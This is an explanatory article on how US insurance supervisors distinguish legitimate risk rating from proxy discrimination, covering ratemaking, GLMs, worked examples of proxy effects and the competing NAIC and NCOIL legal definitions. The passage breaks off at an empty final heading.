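# How insurance supervisors tell legitimate risk rating from proxy discrimination

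## How insurers set prices and what supervisors check

Insurance rating means setting the price of a policy according to the features of the person, property or place it covers. Insurers may generally charge more where they expect larger claims, though the law limits which features they may use. In the United States, each state supervises its own insurance market, and an insurer must usually be able to defend its rates to a state official. Insurers typically do this by showing that higher prices match higher expected claims.

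### From expected loss to a price

An insurer learns what a policy costs only after selling it, so it has to set the price from a forecast. *Basic Ratemaking*, a standard textbook for US property and casualty actuaries by Werner and Modlin, reduces the problem to one equation, in which the premium must cover losses, the expense of handling claims, the insurer's other expenses and a profit.

Most of the work goes into estimating the first term, the expected loss, which is the average claims cost that an insurer predicts for a policyholder, before expenses and profit. It equals the frequency of claims multiplied by their average size. If 2,000,000 insured cars produce 100,000 claims in a year, and those claims cost $300 million, then the frequency is 5%, the average claim is $3,000 and the expected loss is $150 per car. Actuaries predict future claims from past ones, adjusting for inflation,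 changes in the law and changes in the mix of customers.

Insurers add expenses and profit to the expected cost of claims. Suppose a home insurer expects to spend $300 per house on claims and claims handling, plus $25 per policy in fixed expenses. It also needs 25% of the premium for commissions, taxes and other costs that rise with the price, and wants 10% as profit. That leaves 65 cents of each premium dollar to cover the $325, so the average rate has to be $325 / 0.65 = $500.

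An insurer picks a reference profile, sets a base rate for it, and adjusts that rate for everyone else using rating variables, which are features of the policyholder, the insured object or the place. Each variable has levels (territory 1, territory 2 and so on), and each level has a relativity, a multiplier that compares it with the reference level. Werner and Modlin give the example of a fictional home insurer with a base rate of $500 and a customer with no claims in five years, whose new frame house is insured for $215,000.

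| Step | Multiplier | Running price |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | $500.00 |
| Amount of insurance, $215,000 | 1.04 | $520.00 |
| Territory 4 | 1.10 | $572.00 |
| Frame house, fire protection class 7 | 1.15 | $657.80 |
| Underwriting tier C | 1.00 | $657.80 |
| $1,000 deductible | 0.85 | $559.13 |
| New home (20%) and claims-free (10%) discounts | 0.70 | $391.39 |

Extra jewelry cover ($35), higher liability limits ($25) and a policy fee ($50) bring the total to $501. The same house would cost $395 to insure in territory 1, where the relativity is 0.80.

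The underwriting tier often hides several variables behind one number. In this example the insurer assigns the tier from the customer's credit score, years with the company and past losses. The relativities run from 0.80 for tier A to 1.45 for tier D, so the price for this house ranges from $423 to $678. Werner and Modlin observe that insurers have moved new predictive variables into such underwriting rules, which insurers try to keep confidential, and that the distinction between underwriting and rating has become less clear.

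### How actuaries estimate the relativities

Dividing a territory's average loss per house by that of the reference territory can misstate the territory's relativity. Werner and Modlin construct a portfolio in which territory 1's true relativity is 0.63, but this division gives 0.75. Of the 294 houses in territory 1, 179 carry high amounts of insurance, and expensive houses produce larger losses in any territory. The 0.75 therefore includes part of the effect of house value, and an insurer that also charged separately for house value would count that part twice.

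To avoid this, actuaries estimate all the relativities together, and for many years their standard tool has been the generalized linear model (GLM), a form of regression. Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, set out the usual version. It predicts the logarithm of the expected outcome, μ, as a sum:

ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Each x is a rating variable and each β is a coefficient that the software estimates from past policies and claims. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product:

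μ = e^β₀ × e^(β₁x₁) × e^(β₂x₂) × … × e^(βₚxₚ)

This has the same form as the table above, with e^β₀ as the base rate and the other terms as relativities. Actuaries like the multiplicative form partly because it can never produce a negative price. It is also more intuitive, since a 10% surcharge for a traffic violation makes more sense than adding a flat $500 to both a $1,000 policy and a $10,000 policy.

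For a variable with named levels, such as vehicle type, the actuary chooses one level as the base and the model estimates a coefficient for each of the others. In an example from Goldburd and colleagues, sedans are the base for claim frequency. Sport utility vehicles have a coefficient of 1.23, so their relativity is e^1.23 = 3.42. Vans have a coefficient of −0.30 and a relativity of 0.74, which corresponds to a 26% discount. An actuary would be reluctant to offer that discount because the data contain few vans and the p-value is 0.49, so if vans were no different from sedans, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

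Goldburd and colleagues called GLMs "near-ubiquitous" in 2020, and newer methods still build on them. *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing* (Chalk, Deacon and colleagues, 2025) adds penalized regression and lessons from machine learning, but the goal is still a GLM that an insurer can turn into a rating plan. A GLM can separate the effects only of variables the actuary includes. If the model in the territory example had left out house value, territory would have absorbed some of the effect of house value, however the model was built.

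### Why insurers sort by risk

The American Academy of Actuaries gives three reasons for grouping customers by risk: to keep insurers solvent, to treat policyholders equitably and to keep coverage available. The solvency and availability reasons rest largely on adverse selection, the tendency of high-risk customers to buy wherever the price is too low for their risk, while low-risk customers leave.

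Werner and Modlin illustrate adverse selection with two companies that start with identical customers. Half are high-risk and cost $230 a year each to insure; half are low-risk and cost $130. One company charges everyone the average, $180. The other finds a variable that separates the groups and charges each group what it costs. Every year one customer in ten shops around and takes the lower price, so high-risk shoppers go to the flat-rate company and low-risk shoppers to its rival. After one year the flat-rate company has 27,500 high-risk customers and 22,500 low-risk ones, and it loses $250,000. It raises its price to $185, which drives away more of the low-risk group. By year five it charges $197.20, more than two-thirds of its customers are high-risk, and it is still losing money.

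The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification* describes, in its background notes to a proposed professional standard, the assessment societies, which failed after selling life insurance at rates that did not vary with age.

Adverse selection is a weaker argument against a ban that binds every insurer than against one company's decision to stop using a variable. In the two-company example, the first company is harmed because its rival uses a variable that it does not. If a law stops both from using the variable, neither can use it to lure away the other's low-risk customers, though those customers may still buy less insurance or none. That danger is smaller where the law requires people to buy, as with car insurance in most of the United States, and greater in life insurance, where people choose whether to buy and how much. Even in life insurance, it can be modest. Gen Re, a reinsurer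 (a company that insures insurers), reports that the European Union's requirement of unisex prices, in force since the end of 2012, did not greatly change what customers bought.

The equity argument is that each customer should pay for their own risk and only their own risk, a principle Frees and Huang (2021), in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*, describe as actuarial fairness. This argument does not depend on anyone switching insurers. The competing principle is solidarity, under which a pool shares losses and some members may properly subsidize others. Governments run many social insurance schemes on solidarity. Private insurers in competitive markets mostly follow actuarial fairness, and US rate law developed around it.

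### Why prediction has been enough

To sort by risk, an insurer needs a variable that separates high expected losses from low ones, but it does not need to know why the variable does so. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* has covered risk classification by US actuaries in its present form since 2006. It allows an actuary to justify a characteristic by showing that losses correlate with it, without establishing cause and effect (text reproduced in Casualty Actuarial Society, 2023). Under a revision that the Board released for comment in 2023, the actuary should also have a rational explanation that the relationship is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", but would still not need to prove causation.

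The bar is this low for practical reasons. Proving cause can take a very long time. Frees and Huang note that scientists spent decades establishing that smoking causes early death, and a life insurer that waited for proof would have charged smokers and nonsmokers the same rates all that time. In other cases the insurer cannot observe the cause at all. Nobody has an objective measure of a surgeon's skill, so malpractice insurers use board certification, years of experience and past claims, which Werner and Modlin describe as proxies for it. And since rates are meant to forecast cost, a stable correlation is useful whatever the reason for it.

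Actuaries consider more than how well a variable predicts losses. Werner and Modlin also want it to be objective, cheap to collect and hard to falsify, and they favour variables that have a causal link customers can see and that give customers some control over their own classification. A sump pump prevents water damage, and few people resent a discount for owning one. Credit-based scores predict losses strongly, but their use provoked a backlash from consumers who saw no obvious reason why a late card payment should be related to a car accident. These considerations concern public acceptance, however, and an insurer does not fail the traditional legal test solely because it lacks a causal explanation.

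### Who supervises rates, and when

Each US state has an insurance department, usually led by a commissioner, that supervises rates. The commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which drafts model laws and guidance that take legal effect only in states that adopt them. Rules therefore differ by state and by product. For example, an insurer may be allowed to use gender to set rates in one state but not in another.

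States also differ on when the official examines a rate. Under prior approval, the insurer submits a rate filing (the documents that support its prices and rating rules) and cannot charge the new rates until the department approves them or, in many states, until a fixed period passes without an objection. California has required prior approval for car and home insurance since voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988. Under file-and-use, the insurer also submits a filing but can start using the rates without waiting for a decision. The department can review them later and order the insurer to stop using them. Some states let insurers file shortly after the new rates take effect.

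The choice between prior approval and file-and-use affects who loses money from delays and errors. Under prior approval, an insurer with outdated rates keeps losing money while it waits, and Werner and Modlin point out that this would deepen the losses of the flat-rate company in their example. Under file-and-use, customers may pay an unlawful rate for some time before anyone at the department reads the filing closely.

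US states generally do not approve individual life insurance premiums in advance, but their unfair trade practices laws forbid insurers to charge different rates to people of the same class and equal life expectancy. In the European Union, the Solvency II directive bars member states from requiring prior approval or routine notification of premium scales for most insurance. The United Kingdom has no general system of rate filing either, and its Financial Conduct Authority regulates pricing through rules on how firms treat customers. European and British supervisors therefore have fewer opportunities to examine a rating variable before an insurer uses it.

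### The three-part standard

Most US states require property and casualty rates to be "not excessive, not inadequate, and not unfairly discriminatory". The first two conditions concern the level of the rates. Excessive rates overcharge customers, and inadequate ones leave the insurer short of money to pay claims. The third concerns how rates differ between customers.

For decades, actuaries have interpreted all three requirements together. Leong, Moncher and Jordan (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Navigating Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, trace this interpretation to the Casualty Actuarial Society's Statement of Principles on ratemaking, under which a rate meets the standard if it is an "actuarially sound estimate" of all the expected costs of taking on an individual risk. Regulators have relied on the statement too. When the Society rescinded it, a task force of state regulators objected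 that insurers' rating variables were already being publicly criticized for having too little to do with risk. The Society reinstated it in 2021 (Insurance Journal, *They’re Back! Actuarial Society, Under Pressure, Reinstates Ratemaking Rules*, 2021).

On this traditional reading, unfair discrimination means charging different prices for the same expected loss, allowing for differences in expense. Gen Re describes it as treating "the same risks differently". An insurer that charges $230 to a customer it expects to cost $230, and $130 to one it expects to cost $130, discriminates fairly. If it charged both $180, the low-risk customer would have more reason to complain. The insurer must provide an actuarial justification, which is evidence that the difference in price matches a difference in expected loss or expense.

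Besides meeting this test, insurers may not price on race, religion or national origin, even where a difference in price would match a difference in cost. Some states also ban pricing on gender or other characteristics. Colorado has gone further with a statute that considers the results of an insurer's models for protected groups, but most states still rely mainly on the older test and bans.

Neither rule deals with a permitted variable that predicts losses and also tracks race. Huang and Xin, in *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, imagine two drivers of the same age, with comparable cars and many years of safe driving, who live across the street from each other in different ZIP codes. One pays hundreds of dollars more. If claims from that ZIP code cost more on average, the insurer has its actuarial justification, and it has broken no ban because it never used race. Yet the ZIP code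 may be a proxy for race, and that may account for some of the extra charge. The traditional reading only compares price with expected loss, so a supervisor cannot use it to decide whether that part of the charge is lawful. Chalk and colleagues' list of practical problems in building a rating plan includes how to remove the effect of a forbidden variable and whether to keep using the variables correlated with it.

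## How a permitted variable comes to carry a forbidden one

An insurer that prices by ZIP code charges each driver roughly the average loss of the drivers who live there. If race helps to predict losses, the racial makeup of the ZIP code affects that average. Two safe drivers who live on the same street but in different ZIP codes can then pay different prices partly because of race, even if the insurer has never recorded anyone's race.

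### The price with the characteristic and the price without it

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, make this precise by comparing two prices, both before expenses and profit. Write Y for a policyholder's claims cost, X for the permitted rating variables and D for the protected characteristic. The best-estimate price is the expected loss given both:

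μ(x, d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d]

In words, μ(x, d) is the average claims cost of policyholders who have features x and characteristic d. No other price that depends only on x and d has a smaller average squared error, which is where the name comes from. If the law forbids pricing on D, the insurer can leave it out and predict from the rest. The result is the unawareness price, the best prediction of loss from the permitted variables alone:

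μ(x) = E[Y | X = x]

To connect the two, take everyone with the same features x and sort them by d. The average cost of the whole set equals the average of the group averages, weighted by the size of each group:

μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x), summed over every value of d

Here P(d | x) is the share of policyholders with features x who have characteristic d. An insurer that fits a GLM to the permitted variables never calculates these shares and need not hold any data on race. The shares enter the model through the claims data, because the claims from a ZIP code come from the people who live there. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) point out in *What is fair?* that this can happen unintentionally, and that a complex pricing model can make it hard for its users to see.

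### Two towns

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 drivers in town A and 1,000 in town B. A protected characteristic divides them into group 0 and group 1. Each driver's expected loss is $400, plus $100 if the driver lives in town B and $200 if the driver belongs to group 1. Group 1 makes up 20% of the drivers in town A and 70% in town B. The insurer may price on town but not on group.

| | Best-estimate price, group 0 | Best-estimate price, group 1 | Share in group 1 | Unawareness price |
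|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | $400 | $600 | 20% | $440 |
| Town B | $500 | $700 | 70% | $640 |

The unawareness price in town A is 0.8 × $400 + 0.2 × $600 = $440. In town B it is 0.3 × $500 + 0.7 × $700 = $640.

The towns' prices differ by $200, but moving a driver from A to B without changing anything else raises the expected loss by only $100. The other $100 comes from the mix of residents, because group 1's share is 50 percentage points higher in town B and membership adds $200 to the expected loss (0.5 × $200 = $100). This $100 is the proxy effect, the part of a permitted variable's influence on price that exists because the variable carries information about a protected characteristic.

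An insurer that filed these prices would have an actuarial justification, since losses in town B do average $640. It would also be charging drivers partly for the expected losses of others in their town. A group 0 driver in town B has an expected loss of $500 and pays $640, while a group 1 driver in town A has an expected loss of $600 and pays $440. Any ban on pricing by group forces some averaging of this kind within a town. But a ban does not require the insurer to weight the groups by their shares of each town's drivers, and that weighting pushes the two prices a further $100 apart.

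Lindholm and colleagues' 2022 paper has a similar example, with invented health insurance data in which smokers make 0.229 claims per person and nonsmokers 0.176. Much of that 0.053 gap arises because 85% of the smokers are women, against 30% of the nonsmokers, and women in this portfolio claim more often than men whether or not they smoke. Among women alone the gap is 0.027, and among men alone it is 0.007. An insurer that deleted gender from its records but still rated on smoking would charge smokers more partly because most of them are women.

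### When a proxy effect exists

With two groups, the averaging formula splits the difference between the towns' prices into two parts:

μ(B) − μ(A) = [μ(B, 0) − μ(A, 0)] + [P(1 | B) − P(1 | A)] × $200

$200 = $100 + 0.5 × $200

The proxy effect is the final product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. It therefore arises only when the permitted variable predicts the protected characteristic and the characteristic predicts loss among people with the same value of the permitted variable.

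Lindholm and colleagues' 2024 paper has two further portfolios, which differ in whether gender predicts cost among people of the same age. In both, half the customers are women, and women's ages center on 35 and men's on 45, so age predicts gender. In the first portfolio, expected cost depends on age alone. The unawareness price, which is calculated without gender, therefore equals the price calculated with gender at every age, and there is no proxy effect. In the second, women between 20 and 40 cost 20 units more than their age alone would imply, and men of every age cost 10 units less. The expected cost is 15 units for a 25-year-old man and 45 for a 25-year-old woman. Because about 82% of the 25-year-olds in this portfolio are women, the unawareness price for both is about 39.5.

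With only two groups, a permitted variable such as town produces a proxy effect if it predicts group and group predicts loss. With three or more groups, these two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because differences in the mix of groups can cancel out. Suppose three groups have average losses of $400, $500 and $600. A town with equal numbers of each has an average loss of $500, and so does a town split evenly between the groups with the lowest and highest losses. The towns have different mixes, but this adds nothing to the difference in price between them.

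The size of the effect depends on how strongly both conditions hold. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, derive the same product for small changes in a continuous variable, multiplying the change in the probability of belonging to the group by the difference in expected loss between groups. They used it to test whether age acted as a proxy for gender in a public set of motor policies. Each additional year of age lowered the odds that a driver was a woman by only about 1%, and the proxy effects were weak but detectable. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, studied ethnicity in another motor portfolio and found substantial effects for one ethnic group, whose younger drivers were among the more heavily affected.

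The proxy effect also depends on who the insurer's customers are. If group 1 made up 45% of an insurer's customers in both towns, its prices would differ by $100 and contain no proxy effect, even though it sold the same product in the same places. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of a variable whose correlation with a characteristic is absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta, so anyone calling it a proxy has to specify the population.

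Finally, the effect depends on what else is in the model. The $200 that group 1 adds might come not from group membership itself but from longer commutes, older cars or anything else that differs between the groups and that the insurer does not measure. If the insurer began to record the source of the difference, group membership would predict less, and the proxy effect of town would shrink. Lindholm and colleagues (2024) consider the extreme case, in which telematics data (recordings of how a person drives) make gender useless for predicting claims. Gender may still be easy to infer from such data, but the inference no longer affects the price.

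### A proxy effect is not a group price gap

Now suppose that group membership adds nothing to expected loss. Drivers in town B still cost $100 more to insure, and the insurer charges $400 in town A and $500 in town B. Drivers in the same town have the same expected loss and pay the same price, and neither price reflects group membership. But 700 of the 900 group 1 drivers live in town B, compared with 300 of the 1,100 group 0 drivers. Group 1 therefore pays $478 on average and group 0 pays $427, a gap of about $50 that involves no proxy effect.

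Different assumptions about the towns produce other combinations. The proxy effect in this table is the part of the price difference between the towns that comes from the mix of residents.

| What raises expected loss | Group 1 share, A and B | Price in A | Price in B | Proxy effect | Group price gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town only | 20%, 70% | $400 | $500 | $0 | about $50 |
| Group only | 20%, 70% | $440 | $540 | $100 | about $50 |
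| Town and group | 20%, 70% | $440 | $640 | $100 | about $100 |
| Town and group | 70%, 20% | $540 | $540 | −$100 | $0 |

When only town matters, it predicts loss in its own right. When only group matters, town is a pure stand-in for group, and knowing where a driver lives does not improve the prediction of loss once the driver's group is known. In both cases the insurer charges $100 more in town B, and group 1 pays about $50 more on average. Someone who saw only the prices and the group shares could not tell the two cases apart. They would need claims data that also record, or estimate, each driver's group.

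In the last row, most of group 1 lives in the cheaper town. The mix of residents raises the price in town A by exactly enough to cancel the real difference between the towns, so town seems to have no effect and the groups pay the same on average. A supervisor who compared the groups' average prices would find no difference, although drivers in town A pay $100 more, relative to drivers in town B, than the town's own risk justifies. Lindholm and colleagues note the same possibility for smoking. If women claimed more often but smoked less than men, a price that ignored gender would understate the effect of smoking. Removing such a proxy effect would widen the gap between the groups.

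Neither measure can replace the other, and which one matters depends on the purpose of the ban. The proxy effect matters if a ban on pricing by race is meant to keep race from affecting how insurers calculate prices, while the price gap matters, whatever causes it, if the ban is meant to keep one race from paying more than another. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, object to the second aim on practical grounds. A rule requiring prices to be independent of the protected characteristic could stop one insurer from using a variable that its competitor may use, only because their customers differ, even if the variable is a sound measure of risk at both. This is a strong objection to a flat requirement of equal prices, but a weaker one to measuring the gap and asking an insurer to explain it.

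### Stand-ins, legitimate predictors and mixtures

Real rating variables are seldom as clear-cut as the first two rows of the table. Lindholm and colleagues give native language as an example of a nearly pure proxy. Where only members of one race speak a certain language, it identifies race and has little direct connection with claims. Diabetes raises health costs whoever has it, but where it is more common in some ethnic groups, the effect of diabetes on price can also include other cost differences between those groups. Tschantz considers a genetic test for the sickle hemoglobin allele, used to predict sickle cell anemia. The result is associated with race, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race, since it bears directly on the disease and race does not.

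For a mixture, it makes little sense to ask whether the variable is a proxy. *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2026) uses the term "proxy effects", because even a valid risk factor can produce one and the effect depends on how a model uses the variable. In the two-town mixture, a $100 price difference between the towns is justified, but the actual difference is $200. Banning town as a variable would remove the legitimate $100 as well as the proxy effect, and keeping it unadjusted would leave the proxy effect in place. The insurer could instead average the best-estimate prices in the same proportions for both towns, which would keep the legitimate $100 and remove the other $100.

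Such variables are hard to discuss partly because people use the word "proxy" for different things. Tschantz surveys these uses and sorts them into seven relationships among the suspect variable, the characteristic it might stand in for (the "target") and the model's output. The last two columns of the table below apply each relationship to the two towns, first where only town affects loss and then where only group does.

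| Element | What has to be true | Only town matters | Only group matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The variable predicts the characteristic | Yes | Yes |
| Proxy use | The variable affects the price | Yes | Yes |
| Target unused | The model does not use the characteristic itself | Yes | Yes |
| Bottom line impact | Prices are associated with the characteristic | Yes | Yes |
| Consequential | Use of the variable produces that association | Yes | Yes |
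| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the variable because it predicts the characteristic | No | Yes |
| Substitution | The model uses the variable because the characteristic is unavailable | No | Yes |

Five of the seven hold in both cases, including the easiest to check. An auditor could show that town predicts group, that the insurer prices on town, and that group 1 pays more as a result, without showing whether town is a sound rating variable or a pure stand-in for group. That depends on why the model uses town.

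The last two elements usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a model could reach its required accuracy with either the protected characteristic or a variable unrelated to it. If a ban on the characteristic leads the model to use the unrelated variable, that is substitution, but the variable is not standing in for anything. Some fitting methods, by contrast, spread weight over every variable that correlates with loss. Such a method would use a stand-in even if it also had the characteristic, so this use is not substitution.

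Tschantz concludes that no subset of the elements is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination, and doubts that a precise definition could be both useful and faithful to what people mean by the term. Capacity alone is far too broad a test, since almost any two interesting variables are at least weakly correlated. Lindholm and colleagues define proxy discrimination precisely by narrowing the question to whether the price depends on the statistical link between the permitted variables and the characteristic. Their method gives an amount in dollars, but it does not establish whether anyone acted wrongly or how large the amount has to be before a supervisor should care.

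### What learned models add

Even a simple model can produce a proxy effect. A GLM with town as its only variable reproduces the prices of $440 and $640. In learned models, whose structure comes from the data and not from a formula an actuary chose, more variables can carry the characteristic, and they are harder to find.

One way permitted variables come to carry a forbidden one is in combination, even when no single variable looks like a stand-in for it. Suppose half of an insurer's customers belong to group 1, and the insurer records a set of yes-or-no features, each true of 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. Guessing a customer's group from one feature succeeds 60% of the time. If the features are otherwise unrelated, guessing from ten succeeds about 73% of the time, and from a hundred, about 98%. In practice features overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly. A GLM can also combine weak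 signals, but insurers who use learned models often do so because those models can handle many more variables.

Permitted variables can also carry a forbidden one through interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Suppose group 1 consists of city drivers with old cars and country drivers with new ones, and group 0 consists of everyone else. If the four combinations of address and car are equally common, group 1 makes up half of city drivers, half of country drivers, half of old-car owners and half of new-car owners. Neither feature predicts group by itself, but the two together identify it perfectly. If group 1 costs $600 and group 0 costs $400, a GLM with one relativity for each feature charges everybody $500. A decision tree that divides customers by address and then by car charges $600 and $400, which the ban on pricing by group was supposed to prevent.

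In a more natural example from Tschantz, the language a family speaks at home predicts whether its members are immigrants much better once the country they live in is known. An actuary could add such a combination to a GLM by hand, but would then have to defend it. Boosted trees, which are sequences of small decision trees each fitted to the errors of the ones before, can pick up the combination without anyone choosing it. But more flexible models do not always rely more on a given proxy. Tschantz describes a case in which a simple model uses a noisy proxy for the forbidden characteristic, while a more flexible model ignores that proxy because it can build a better one from two other variables.

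Côté and colleagues tested how much information about an excluded characteristic remains in other variables, using data on about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017. They chose credit score, split into high and low, as the characteristic to exclude, partly because of its links with race and income. They fitted boosted trees to 16 other variables describing the driver, the vehicle and the location. The most important of these, years of driving experience, was strongly correlated with credit score.

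The price gap between the two credit groups is measured here as the average amount by which one group's prices would have to move to match the distribution of the other's. With credit score in the model, the gap was about $117, for a coverage whose average loss was about $190 a year. Without credit score, it was still about $63. Most of that $63 comes from differences in experience and other features that themselves predict claims, rather than from a proxy effect. The proxy effect alone differed between the groups by about $13 on the same measure. Most customers gained slightly from it, while a minority could pay 15% to 30% too much.

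Customers outside the costlier group can also pay too much. One profile in the study is a 19-year-old man with three years' driving experience and a good credit score who otherwise resembles people with poor scores. When the model leaves out credit score, his price is far from his best-estimate price, for the same reason that a group 0 driver in town B pays $640. These results come from one insurer and one type of claim, and the size of the effect would differ for race.

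### Why deleting variables one at a time fails

Removing the variable most closely related to the characteristic does little when many weak features together predict it. With a hundred such features, removing any one leaves the accuracy of the guess at about 98%. An insurer could test every variable in turn, find that none matters much, and still have a model whose prices closely track the characteristic.

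Overlapping variables cause the same problem even when there are only two. In an example from Tschantz, two variables are exact copies. Ridge regression, which discourages large coefficients, gives each a coefficient of 0.5. If the insurer deletes one and refits the model, the other's coefficient rises to 1 and no price changes. Lasso regression, a related method that sets some coefficients to zero, might give all the weight to either copy, so a reviewer who saw only the final model might conclude that the other variable was irrelevant to the price.

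A reviewer can measure how much a model relies on a variable by replacing the variable's value with the average for everyone, without refitting the model, and seeing how prices change. If the insurer instead refits the model without the variable, the remaining variables can take over its role. Refitting is closer to what would happen if a supervisor banned the variable.

Removing every variable that predicts the characteristic would eliminate the proxy effect, but also the information those variables carry about risk. In the two-town example, the insurer would have to charge all 2,000 drivers the overall average of $540, and its rates would no longer reflect the $100 difference due to the towns themselves. In real data, nearly every rating variable has some correlation with race or income, so insurers might have very little left to rate on.

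## Competing legal definitions of proxy discrimination

Since lawmakers cannot ban every variable that correlates with race, they have defined proxy discrimination in different ways, and a price that is lawful under one definition can be unlawful under another. *Defining Discrimination In Insurance* (2022), a guide for actuaries, describes how the industry uses the competing terms without choosing between them.

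The definitions differ widely when applied to the two towns. If an insurer ignores group membership, it charges $440 in town A and $640 in town B, where most of group 1 lives. A proxy effect accounts for $100 of that $200 difference. Group 1 pays more on average than group 0, about $596 against $495, but it also costs more to insure, about $678 against $427.

### Actuarial justification as a complete answer

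The usual industry position is that a price difference that matches a difference in expected loss is lawful unless the legislature has banned the variable that produces it. Nat Shapo, a lawyer and former director of the Illinois insurance department, defends this position in *Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law* (2020), a paper for state policymakers. He describes a core rule of cost-based pricing, to which legislatures add exceptions for variables they consider socially unacceptable. "There is no third step," he writes, so in his view a neutral variable's effect on a protected group does not matter.

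The wording of many rate statutes supports Shapo. In Nevada, for example, a rate is unfairly discriminatory if it "clearly fails to reflect equitably the difference in expected losses and expenses". Courts have tended to agree. When Florida's commissioner tried to ban rating by sex, marital status and school grades because none of them had been shown to cause losses, an appeals court rejected the ban in 1983, holding that the most equitable factors are the most actuarially sound. Shapo also points out that after Congress left insurance to the states in 1945, they modeled their rating laws on a federal statute that requires a seller who charges two buyers different prices for the same goods to show a difference in cost.

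The two towns pass this test, and they would still pass if losses depended only on group and town were purely a stand-in for it. Shapo cites a Missouri regulator's report that concluded that higher payouts seemed to account entirely for higher urban rates. Such a finding is good evidence that a surcharge does not exceed losses, but it cannot rule out a proxy effect, because the payouts in town B already include the extra cost of its group 1 residents.

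### The term that regulators left undefined

In August 2020 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted principles for artificial intelligence under which companies should "avoid proxy discrimination against protected classes", but it did not define proxy discrimination. Meeting materials from NAIC (2021) present this wording alongside competing versions from other bodies. One, attributed to the Federal Trade Commission, depends on whether a variable "acts in whole or in part as a statistical proxy" for an excluded variable such as race.

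The NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023 did not settle the definition of proxy discrimination. It describes how regulators expect insurers to govern AI systems under existing law and is neither a model law nor a regulation, as InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* notes. Before the vote, Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, proposed deleting the word "bias" because "we don't really have agreement on what it is", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. A lawyer quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *7 states adopt AI rules; insurer compliance called 'significant lift'* thought the bulletin's reference to the 2020 principles could imply a duty to check systems' outputs for proxy discrimination, but acknowledged that the bulletin does not discuss it.

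An industry representative told legislators in November 2025 that more than 25 states had adopted the bulletin. In those states, a supervisor who objects to the prices in the two towns can cite the principles but has no test to apply. The supervisor must then decide under the state's rate statute, which in most states requires actuarial justification.

### NCOIL's requirement of intent

The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a body of state lawmakers that drafts model laws, defined proxy discrimination in 2021, partly because the NAIC had not. Its *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026) defines the term as "the intentional substitution of a neutral factor" for a protected one, "for the purpose of discriminating against a consumer". The protected characteristics are race, color, creed, national origin and sexual orientation. In a state that adopted the act, this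 definition would also apply to regulators' guidance documents, including any that use the NAIC's undefined phrase.

Under the act, a rate can be unfairly discriminatory even if the insurer can justify it actuarially, so NCOIL departs from the position that justification always suffices. The departure is small because, in a competitive market, the commissioner can disapprove a rate as unfairly discriminatory only if it classifies risk by race, color, creed or national origin. The act presumes that a market is competitive unless the commissioner finds otherwise after a hearing. The proxy definition is in a separate paragraph, so a commissioner in a competitive market would have to argue that a deliberate stand-in for race is itself a classification by race.

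The insurer in the two towns has not committed proxy discrimination under this definition, because it rates on town only because town predicts claims. That remains true even if town predicts claims only because it correlates with group, unless someone chose town in order to charge group 1 more.

NCOIL's *Special Committee on Race in Insurance Underwriting Interim Committee Meeting Draft Minutes* (2021) records the sponsors' reasons. Senator Neil Breslin of New York cited dictionary definitions to argue that a proxy is something a person authorizes. He said that a definition that didn't require intent would turn proxy discrimination into disparate impact, a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group. Erin Collins of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade association, warned that a test based on outcomes could eliminate almost any variable. If women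 with some protected characteristic happened to drive two-year-old cars more often than other people, she said, an insurer might have to stop rating on the age of the car.

Her example works against a rule that forbids every unequal outcome, but less well against a rule that lets the insurer justify the variable, since the age of a car affects the cost of repairing it. Breslin's linguistic argument is also weakened by one of the dictionary definitions he read out, which covers anything people use to represent something else they are trying to measure. Actuaries use the word in this sense when they call board certification a proxy for a surgeon's skill.

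Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, objected that regulators who had long acted against proxies for race would now have to prove intent. He proposed defining proxy discrimination as the use of a permitted factor that, because of its correlation with a protected characteristic, "causes unnecessary, disproportionate outcomes". The committee adopted the sponsors' version by a vote of seven to three.

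NCOIL's later work on AI has not changed the definition. NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a June 2025 draft, would require a qualified person to make any decision to deny a claim and does not mention proxy discrimination. Its sponsor called it "strictly related to claims" in NCOIL's *Financial Services & Multi-Lines Issues Committee Draft Minutes* (2025). A rival proposal from an insurance technology group would have insurers check their models for bias, including models used for rating. NCOIL's *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026) urges states to promote "fair discrimination" in AI rules but does not define the phrase. The July 2026 agenda in NCOIL's *30 Day Materials and General Schedule* (2026) omits the AI act and lists the Modernization Act for renewal. NCOIL re-adopted the Modernization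 Act on July 18 with its intent requirement.

### Usefulness as a stand-in

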